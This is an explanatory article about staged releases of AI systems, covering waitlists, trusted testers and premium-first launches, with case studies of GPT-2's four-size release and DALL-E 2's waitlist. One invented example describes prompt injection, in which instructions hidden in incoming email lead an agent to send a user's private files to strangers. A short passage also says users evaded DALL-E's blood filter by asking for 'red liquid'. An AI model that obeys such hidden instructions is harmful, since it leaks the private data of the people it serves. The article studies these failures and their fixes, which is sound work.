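# Waitlists, trusted testers and premium-first launches: what staged access to AI systems was for and what it found

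## What is an access stage, and how can its purpose be judged?

AI companies often release a new system to some people first and to everyone else later. One launch can include more than one of these steps. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, software developers could join a waitlist for text input, while only one partner received image input. AIwire (2023), a trade news site, reported that the partner was Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, and that even paying ChatGPT subscribers could not yet use image input.

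An *access stage* is a period in which a system is open to some people or organisations and closed to others who want it. The next, larger stage is the *wider release*. The last stage is often *general availability*, when anyone who meets the ordinary terms (an account, a minimum age, perhaps a fee) can use the system. A developer may delay general availability because it lacks the computers to serve everyone, has a subscription to sell, or wants to see what goes wrong among a few thousand users before millions arrive. People waiting for access can't tell from the wait alone which of these reasons applies.

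### Hosted access and published weights

A trained model consists of *weights*, numbers set during training, often many billions of them. A developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone with strong enough hardware run and alter the model. Or it can keep them on its own computers and offer *hosted access* through a website or an *API*, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

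Under hosted access, every request passes through machines that the provider controls. The provider can therefore monitor use, cap the number of requests and block a user at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). It can also close the whole system. Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after the public had pointed out risks such as disinformation (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). In a later case, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, became unavailable to customers. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations, once the US government had approved.

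Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that once the public has downloaded a model's published weights, no one can recall every copy. Websites that host the files can remove them, which stops many casual users, but determined people will have kept copies or will find them elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix.

A developer that plans both kinds of access therefore has to offer hosted access first, and has to learn whatever it hopes to learn before it releases the weights. The hosted stage can be short. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and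 published the weights 11 days later.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

Solaiman, a researcher at the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, published the standard scholarly description of gradual release in 2023. It draws on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let outsiders study and audit more of the system but give the developer less control over what happens to it.

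On this definition, a developer carrying out a *staged release* releases a system in steps over a predetermined period and uses the time between steps to reduce risk, for example by watching for malicious use and researching possible harms. Solaiman's main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. There is no standard interval between steps, but Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, so eleven or twelve days leaves very little time for it.

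Staged release differs from the other five levels in the list because it describes a process over time rather than a state a system can be in, so a single staged release may pass through several of the others. More important for judging real cases, its definition includes a purpose, which is to use the time between steps to reduce risk. A waitlist that exists only because the servers are full would not qualify, although an applicant could not tell the difference. The term "access stage" does not imply a purpose, so what a stage was for remains a question of fact.

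Solaiman and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 and distinguished release from access. Release is whether a developer has made some part of a system available, while access is whether people can use it in practice. That depends on money, hardware, technical skill and basic matters such as whether the model works well in their language. Solaiman and colleagues also consider who should get access. Admitting more people means that more will benefit and more might do harm, and it makes misuse harder to manage. But a developer who admits only a small group, selected by field of expertise, may shut out people whose contribution nobody foresaw, which is a real objection to using a hand-picked stage to discover problems.

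The 2023 gradient is still in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from it and presents it alongside Shevlane's idea of *structured access*, in which a developer offers a model through a controlled interface to enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission.

### Five kinds of stage, and who picks the users

Staging by model size restricts which versions of a model are available rather than who can use them. The developer publishes a smaller, weaker version for anyone who wants it and holds back the larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

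A *waitlist* is a list of applicants whom the developer admits at its own pace and by its own criteria, not necessarily in the order they applied. The developer may prefer researchers, large customers or people in one country, and it rarely has to tell applicants which groups it prefers.

*Trusted testers* are outsiders a developer picks to use a system before the public does, usually in exchange for feedback. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes how Google recruited them in 2026 for its AI assistant app, Gemini. Applicants filled in a form about their age, region, profession and use of AI tools, including rival assistants. Places were limited and not guaranteed. Google wanted "power users" who enjoy trying new technology. Such people probably give detailed reports, but they are a poor sample of the public, and their testing may not reveal the mistakes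 novices make.

In a *premium-first launch*, the developer opens a feature to its most expensive subscription tier before the cheaper ones. The developer sets the price, and users decide whether to pay it for early access. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) advertise a subscription called AI Ultra, from $100 a month, with "priority access to our newest AI advancements". The same notes describe a launch with two kinds of stage. On 19 May 2026, Google began opening Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks for users, to trusted testers. It promised a beta version to adult Ultra subscribers in the United States in the following weeks.

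*Vetted access* is for organisations that the developer or a government has checked. The developer may choose the users jointly with a government, as the US government's part in restoring Mythos 5 suggests. Vetted access can also apply to only one version of a model. TechSpot reports that Anthropic used the same underlying model for Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, which was open to the general public.

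Developers also use the label *research preview* for a product they release early and describe as unfinished. The label does not show who has access. OpenAI applied it to GPT-4's image input when only one partner had the feature, but a developer could also apply it to a product open to everyone.

### Capacity, commerce and safety

*Capacity rationing* means limiting users because there is too little computing power to serve everyone. Each answer from a large model occupies expensive chips, and too many requests at once slow the service for everybody. OpenAI gave this reason for admitting developers to GPT-4 gradually.

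*Commercial rationing* means limiting users to earn revenue, sell subscriptions, reward partners or create publicity. A paid tier is the obvious way to do this, though restricting access can also draw attention to the product.

The safety reason for staging access is that a small group of users limits the damage while the developer learns. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes beta tests and gated access as steps during which a developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards before fully releasing a model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. A company might limit its API to vetted users, expand access based on monitoring, or withhold the weights at first.

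One stage can serve all three purposes. Suppose a developer admits 500 companies to a new model. Its computing bill stays low, the 500 have a reason to sign contracts, and a dangerous fault can reach only 500 customers. Solaiman notes that even a cap on requests both hinders harmful use and protects the servers from overload. Because the purposes overlap, outsiders unsurprisingly argue about motives. When Anthropic restricted an earlier Mythos model in April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported a discussion on Reddit about whether the talk around it was hype or marketing, with commenters recalling GPT-2. Such suspicion settles little, because a stage that pays for itself may still protect people, and a stage set up out of sincere concern for safety may yield no findings.

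### Three tests

What a developer wrote, found and changed is easier to establish than what it privately wanted. Three questions therefore apply to every access stage.

1. What reason did the developer give at the time?
2. What safety finding did anyone record during the stage?
3. What changed in the wider release because of that finding?

It matters when a developer gave its reason for limiting access. A reason given on launch day commits the developer to something, while one given a year later may be coloured by how things turned out. The terms of admission can also support or undercut the stated reason. If the reason is safety, one would expect rules about who may apply and for what use, and for access to expand after some result. If the reason is capacity, access should expand when new hardware is added.

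A *safety finding* is a recorded observation about harm, misuse or failure made during an access stage. It must be specific enough for a reader to tell what went wrong. Statements such as "users complained that the model was slow" or "we learned a great deal" do not count.

The last question is the hardest because answering it requires showing cause. A filter that appears after a stage may have been planned all along, so the evidence has to connect what was observed to the later change, whether that is a new safeguard, a narrower feature, a delay or a cancellation. This is somewhat unfair to a stage that finds nothing alarming and lets the wider release go ahead, because it leaves little evidence of its influence. The best remedy is for the developer to write down beforehand what result would stop the wider release. Companies that sign the EU code accept a version of this by agreeing to define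 what level of risk is acceptable and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that exceeds it.

### Who found the problem, and who wrote it down

Early users differ from *red teamers*, whom a developer asks to look for harmful or unsafe behaviour. A US executive order of 2023, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes, describes red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in a system, often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. Ordinary early users want a picture, a summary or a working program, and they come across faults by accident or exploit them for their own ends. The two groups tend to find different problems, because experts can probe for dangers that few users would recognise, while users have habits and mishaps that no tester thought of.

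A safeguard introduced with a wider release may not be a result of the early access that came before it. Before GPT-4's launch, more than 50 outside experts tried to get the model to behave harmfully, and their work led OpenAI to collect extra training data so that it would better refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Nobody had yet been admitted from the waitlist. Safeguards can also come from internal tests by a company's own staff, which makes it similarly hard to tell whether early access contributed to them.

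The other difficulty is that the developer's own account is usually the only record. This is often a *system card*, a published description of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. The company that writes the card also chose the users, holds the logs and gains if the launch looks careful. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though some of the drop may reflect stricter questions and a different set of companies. The companies' weakest areas of disclosure included the use and impact of models after launch, which are the subjects that bear on an access stage.

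Outside evaluators can fill only part of the gap. They often work with limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). So when a stage has no published finding, there may have been none, nobody may have looked, or the company may have kept it private.

### An invented example

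Suppose a company called Larch builds an agent that reads and answers email. On 1 March it admits 2,000 people from a waitlist of 50,000. It says it is limiting access because it is short of servers and wants to study misuse. Over eight weeks the 2,000 users give the agent 400,000 tasks, or 200 each. Larch finds in its logs 120 cases, or 3 per 10,000 tasks, of *prompt injection*, in which an agent mistakes instructions hidden in a web page or document for its user's own. In each case the instructions are in an incoming email, and the agent sends a private file to a stranger.

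Larch adds a step that asks the user to confirm before any file leaves the account. Larch then replays the 120 attacks, and the new step stops 114. In May it opens the agent, with the confirmation step, to a million people, and its system card describes the attacks and the fix.

The stated reason for the stage is part capacity and part safety. The stage passes the test for a safety purpose, even though it also rationed servers, because it produced a specific finding and the record links a change to that finding. A rough estimate of its value assumes a million people with the same habits. They would set 200 million tasks, and the original agent would have leaked about 60,000 files. If the repair works as well in real use as it did in the replay, that number would fall to about 3,000.

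The verdict would change if a few details were different. If Larch's red team had found the attack in February and the agent had included the confirmation step from the first day, the credit would go to the red team. If Larch had logged the 120 cases but then opened access in May, when new servers arrived, without changing the agent, the finding would have had no effect and the stage would have served to ration capacity, whatever the announcement promised.

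Larch also could not have learned much about rare faults from a log with no failures. If a failure occurs on average once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing it in 400,000 tasks is about one in three. Larch would need around three million tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Among the million users of the wider release, the same failure would occur about 200 times.

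## Did releasing GPT-2 in four sizes change what was released?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue a few opening lines coherently for a page or more, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, no earlier public model had written so fluently, and OpenAI warned that people might use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts.

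OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the weights of a much smaller version. Three larger versions followed over the next nine months. OpenAI first said the three smallest versions had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters (another word for weights), and later revised the figures.

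| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, first detection results |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for the full model's text |

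The February announcement contained no such schedule. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated that update as a revision of OpenAI's stance. GPT-2 therefore began as a partial release and became a staged one three months later, which does not quite fit the standard definition, in which the steps run over a predetermined period. Irene Solaiman, who later wrote that definition, was the lead author of OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2.

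OpenAI's staff had mixed reasons for holding the model back. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with OpenAI employees and traces the decision to 2018, when employees trying out early versions began to compare them to deepfakes for text. Some people they consulted urged them not to release anything before the US midterm elections that November. In January 2019, Google researchers described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application of their own work, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject before others did. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, also described the decision as partly symbolic. Cameron thought AI researchers needed to start changing their publishing habits while it still looked like a joke, so that they would be ready when it mattered.

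### What OpenAI did between the releases

When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it judged that the risk of misuse was higher than for the small model but substantially lower than for the full one. It also thought that many others could already train a similar model. The factors it weighed included how easily people could get coherent text from each size, what uses it had seen, and how soon others would publish equivalents.

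In May, OpenAI also released about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each model size and setting. Researchers could use these to study bias and detection in the full model's text without access to the model. This was an easy way to let outsiders work on these problems, though they could not choose the prompts or retrain the model.

OpenAI's staff also watched online forums for signs of misuse. By November, they had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This evidence also covered only the weaker versions the public had, as it would in any release staged by size. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable. A spammer who found the medium model too erratic would have left no trace, but might have used the large one.

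OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions of GPT-2 with partners in May, and in August it named the four research institutions studying them. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, and the University of Oregon looked at bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text can still be detected after someone retrains the model on specialised material.

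### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell produced the result that OpenAI later cited in favour of release, but their first figures weighed against it. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show readers, to imitate a disinformation campaign. The 72 per cent therefore reflects that person's selection as well as GPT-2's writing, and it is little help in estimating how much a bigger model would add.

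For the follow-up, the researchers generated articles automatically, without having someone pick out the good ones, and asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI wrote that the small second gain made it "more inclined to release" the full model.

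The inference is reasonable, but it depends on which version is used as the baseline. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774 million version because that version was already public. Against the 355 million version, the gain would have been 0.84. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, every gain can look small even when the total is large. The automated test also leaves out the case that the first study had imitated, a propagandist with an editor. Such a propagandist cares how many attempts it takes to get a usable article, which an average score for unselected text captures only indirectly.

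The Middlebury researchers used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts to give it a particular style or skill. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, but they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that a machine had written it.

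This finding matters for publishing weights because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them without the developer knowing. OpenAI kept more control over its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 as a hosted private beta.

OpenAI trained its own detector, a second language model, to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages. It identified about 95 per cent of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to work on its own, and said that people would need to combine it with human judgment, information about where a text came from, and public education. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

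The bar is so high because most text is written by people. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

Text from larger models was harder to detect, but a detector trained on that text was more accurate and more robust. OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the full model. It also published the detector, while admitting that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

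### Imitators and replicators

Staging can delay misuse only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model first. OpenAI recognised this in February, when it wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results and that its strategy would initially limit how many did so. Shevlane puts the cost of the necessary computing at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many university groups could afford.

Some groups that could have undercut OpenAI followed its example and held back their own large models. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER to write fake news so that they could learn how to detect it. Test participants rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. When the team announced GROVER in May 2019, it withheld the largest version, a decision that Lawfare attributes partly to OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs, a start-up,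 released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because GPT-2 and GROVER models of that size were already public. Hugging Face also declined to release a large GPT-2.

GROVER's lead author, Rowan Zellers, nevertheless disagreed with OpenAI's policy. He told Shevlane that the greatest danger lay in not releasing such models, since researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built one. The GROVER team published its training code and sent the largest model to researchers who asked for it by email. Zellers vetted applicants largely by looking up their names on a search engine.

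In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a replica of the full GPT-2 and a plan to publish it. Leahy had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the possible misuses in a call, which shifted Leahy's views somewhat but not the plan. Leahy changed course after talking to a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought GPT-2 would do little harm, but argued that AI laboratories would one day need time to check far more powerful systems, and that publishing the replica would help to establish a habit of punishing those that waited. Leahy withheld the model, which turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

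The restraint did not last. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a full-size model. Later that month two graduate students from Brown University published one. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team. Their model generally predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. In September Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of a conspiracy theory forum. The GROVER team then released its largest model too, on the grounds that others were now available.

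### Could any finding have stopped the full release?

GPT-2's record is clear on the first of the three tests. OpenAI gave safety as its reason on launch day and named the harms it feared. Capacity rationing can't explain the delay, because people who download weights run them on their own machines, and OpenAI was not selling early access. OpenAI also stated the symbolic purpose in the original announcement, saying it hoped to prompt a discussion of how AI researchers should publish risky work.

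The nine months also produced safety findings. The propaganda result and the weakness of the detectors are both specific enough to show what could go wrong. But they came from researchers who had the larger models or their output, and the public's use of the smaller versions contributed little to them. OpenAI could have arranged the same studies without publishing any weights. Staging the release by size added the chance to watch ordinary use, in which OpenAI saw mainly benign projects, such as a tool that completes programmers' code.

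The evidence on the third test is much thinner. OpenAI's posts don't mention any finding that led it to change the model or postpone a release. In August it wrote that the early Cornell figures and similar research had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, and in the same post it released a model twice the size of the last. The findings did affect the detector and the *model card* that came with the weights. A model card is a short document describing a model's limits, and this one drew on OpenAI's own checks for gender, racial and religious bias. These additions were modest, and OpenAI thought the detector was not enough on its own.

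OpenAI said in August that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the full model. It never set a threshold, such as a credibility score or detection rate, that would halt the release, so nobody can check whether the findings met one. *Staged release*, a reference post on the subject, distinguishes fixing the problems found along the way from taking them into account in the full release, and OpenAI did only the second with GPT-2.

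By November, OpenAI's choice mattered less. If the last Cornell survey had produced an alarming score, OpenAI could have kept its own weights private, but a malicious user could already have downloaded a similar model from Brown or Salesforce. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI said publicly that it had continued with its original plan, even after larger models had appeared, to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

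An alarming result in the spring or early summer might have had more effect. The groups that had replicated GPT-2 were still withholding their models, and OpenAI was in contact with several of them, so it could have shown them the evidence. Leahy's case suggests that some would have listened, though an argument about future systems persuaded Leahy after details of GPT-2's dangers had not. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a model like the full GPT-2 from malicious users for about four to seven months.

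### The critics of 2019 and the replies

Policy specialists mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, but most machine-learning researchers did not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many researchers saw this as a deliberate attempt to attract media attention and thought it would make the work harder to verify. One joked online about the danger of a model that had beaten the previous record on a standard test by only 0.8 points.

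The suspicion of a publicity stunt had some basis. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration version. Shevlane offers a less cynical explanation for why the suspicion lasted. A laboratory that wants to hold back a model for safety has to argue that the model can do something new, and other researchers will hear this as a claim to scientific credit. Large companies already had a reputation for taking more than their share of that credit. Any honest warning would therefore have sounded like advertising, so the suspicion is poor evidence about OpenAI's motives either way.

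The objection about research is harder to answer. The Gradient's open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asked OpenAI to release GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI had been wrong. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students from Brown, later argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so withholding GPT-2 slowed defenders more than replicators. OpenAI found that detectors improve when trained on text from larger models, which supports part of Cohen's argument. OpenAI's partnerships and published samples helped somewhat, but most researchers still lacked the model, and Shevlane concludes that OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of giving researchers access. GROVER's email list shows that a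 middle course was possible, though such loose vetting would hardly have stopped a determined impostor.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging the release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar long-term grounds, as the only sustainable way to do AI research. Clark told critics that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work, would need past examples of how to handle risky research. He said OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

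### Was the caution a mistake?

The argument resumed in March 2025, this time between OpenAI and one of the people who had planned the release. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. If so, a developer could prepare only by practising on present systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and believed that the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*.

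Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of its GPT-2 announcement, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at every step, and many security experts had thanked the company for it. Brundage wrote that none of this had rested on a belief in sudden leaps. Brundage's larger worry was that if a company treats GPT-2 as an embarrassing false alarm, the next person who raises a concern will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop it from releasing products. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

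The sources from 2019 support Brundage on the narrower point. In its announcements, OpenAI discussed spam, fake news and impersonation, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. Cameron expected rapid, accelerating progress over several years. OpenAI's later account still has some basis, because Cameron and Clark both described the release as practice for more serious cases, and practice does involve more caution than the present danger requires. OpenAI's error was to tie this caution to a particular theory of how AGI would arrive, since practising for serious cases doesn't require expecting a sudden leap.

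Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that critics in 2019 were demanding the immediate, irreversible release of a model whose effects nobody understood. The effects turned out to be negligible, but OpenAI learned this while it could still hold something back, and Mowshowitz thinks the fears look silly only in hindsight. He goes too far in suggesting that OpenAI could have turned the model off. Staging only let OpenAI withhold the next size, because it could not recall weights it had already published.

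GPT-2 also looks smaller in hindsight. By 2024, anyone could train a comparable model for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). That year Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to the problem of an investor who can be right about where things are heading but has little chance of getting the timing right.

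## What did DALL-E 2's waitlist change before anyone could sign up?

DALL-E 2 is an image generator that OpenAI introduced in April 2022. A user typed a description, such as a koala dunking a basketball, and within seconds received several pictures of it. The system could also alter part of a photograph or produce variations on one. Unlike GPT-2, DALL-E 2 was something OpenAI offered only as a hosted service.

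In February OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL-E 2 for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to open it only to trusted users at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI took the advice, and Vox reported about 400 early users, a mix of OpenAI's employees and board members with hand-picked academics and creative workers. OpenAI later gave a figure of 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, which may leave out its employees and board members.

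| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | A few hundred chosen people | Free, no commercial use |
| From 18 May | Up to 1,000 more each week from the waitlist | Free, no commercial use |
| From 20 July | 1 million people invited from the waitlist over several weeks | Some free credits each month, more for sale, commercial use allowed |
| From 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Still a beta, without the waitlist |

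These dates come from OpenAI's announcements at the time. A timeline in its later post *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) instead places the preview in March and the paid beta in June.

OpenAI widened access in very unequal steps. In the nine weeks between 18 May and 20 July, it planned to admit at most 9,000 people from the waitlist. At that pace, admitting a million would have taken about 19 years.

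OpenAI gave safety as the reason for going slowly. Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that the company hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022) reported that OpenAI's officials feared a server meltdown if too many people used DALL-E at once, and that the company limited each user's daily use to reduce the strain. In June OpenAI cut the number of pictures per request from ten to six so that it could let more people in, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. The waitlist therefore also rationed capacity, although OpenAI did not say so in its May and July announcements.

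### The May figures

By 18 May users had made more than 3 million pictures. Jang reported that fewer than 0.05 per cent of the pictures users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

OpenAI didn't say how many pictures people had downloaded or shared, so these percentages give only an upper bound on the number of flags and violations. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been at most 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. If they had downloaded or shared one in ten, there would have been at most 150 flags and 45 confirmed violations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) treated 450 as the actual number of violations.

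The confirmation rate shows that about seven flags in ten were false alarms, but not how many violations went unnoticed. The count excluded pictures that users viewed but never saved, and requests that the filters refused. OpenAI had also asked early users not to share realistic pictures containing faces. Jang thought this had limited harm, and it may well have, but it also meant that the figures left out the pictures most likely to deceive someone.

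Three million pictures is a large sample, but it came from few people. If there were still about 400 users, each had made about 7,500 pictures on average. If one member of the public in 1,000 would try to make abusive images, a random group of 400 would contain no such person about two times in three, and OpenAI had not picked its group at random. At that rate, the 1.5 million people using DALL-E by late September would include about 1,500 such people. The May figures are therefore good evidence that trusted users mostly behaved themselves, but weak evidence of how the public would behave. OpenAI gave no updated rates when it announced the beta in July or open sign-up in September, though by then it had admitted a broader group whose behaviour would have been better evidence.

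### Bias and the "12x" result

When OpenAI opened the beta, it listed several safety improvements that it said drew on the research preview. The improvement most clearly linked to early users concerned bias. Requests for a lawyer had tended to produce white men, and those for a nurse had produced only women. OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population, which applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022) dates the announcement to 18 July. OpenAI applied the technique at the system level and did not explain in the announcement how it worked.

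OpenAI reported that in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was in place. It didn't give the two percentages behind this ratio. The earlier one can't have been higher than about 8 per cent, because 12 times anything larger would exceed 100. A rise from 1 per cent to 12 and a rise from 8 per cent to 96 would both fit, but would mean very different things for someone using DALL-E.

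OpenAI knew about the problem before early users reported it. The risk document that accompanied the preview included examples of biased pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. Users then flagged more biased and sensitive images, which OpenAI says helped it design and evaluate the technique. This is the strongest evidence of the preview's value, because OpenAI linked the users' reports to a change, which came two days before the invitations to a million people. But outsiders can't tell how much the reports added to what OpenAI already knew. Some academic researchers also complained that OpenAI's secrecy about its training data kept them from studying where the stereotypes came from.

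### Filters, monitoring and the earlier work on training data

OpenAI also said that the preview had helped it make its content filters more accurate and refine its automated and human monitoring. These claims are plausible, since the preview supplied the kind of user requests that a filter has to sort, and Jang had mentioned improvements to the text filters as early as May. But they are hard to check, because OpenAI published no before-and-after error rates and did not link any specific fix to a specific failure. Michigan Public found that in July users could still get round the ban on blood by asking for "red liquid".

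OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL-E's training data before it trained the model, so this measure did not come from the preview, although *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists it beside the company's improved filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff built classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find violent and sexual pictures. They set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because they could teach a model something later more easily than make it forget. The classifiers removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of the discarded pictures broke no rule.

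To test the filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced explicit material less often, as intended. But when staff prompted it with "a ceo", it showed almost only men, while the unfiltered one had already shown more men than women. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women more often in sexualised settings, so a filter for sexual images removed more pictures of them.

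OpenAI corrected this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had removed disproportionately. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. The remaining pictures are two-thirds cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. After OpenAI applied the method to its own data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from those in the original data by only about 1 per cent.

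The same team checked whether a model would copy pictures it had trained on. They gave it 50,000 captions from its training data and found a few hundred true copies, mostly of simple graphics that appeared many times in the data with small differences. The team then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and a model trained on the rest produced no copies in the same test.

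OpenAI documented this internal work, which didn't require a waitlist, far better than anything it learned from the preview. It published the measurement, a likely cause, the fix and a second measurement.

### The rules on faces

At the start of the preview, OpenAI relied on asking people not to share realistic faces. On 21 June it emailed testers to say they could now share such pictures, as long as the people in them did not exist. According to the email, quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, two new safeguards made this possible. DALL-E would reject attempts to depict any public figure, not just politicians as before, and it would refuse uploaded photographs of faces.

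This replaced a request to users with a restriction in the software. A request may be enough for a few hundred hand-picked people who want to keep their access, but it would do little to restrain a million strangers, so the change was sensible preparation for the beta. OpenAI published no case from the preview of someone uploading a face to deceive people. It described the ban as a way to minimise the risk of deceptive images, so the ban looks more like a precaution than a response to actual misuse.

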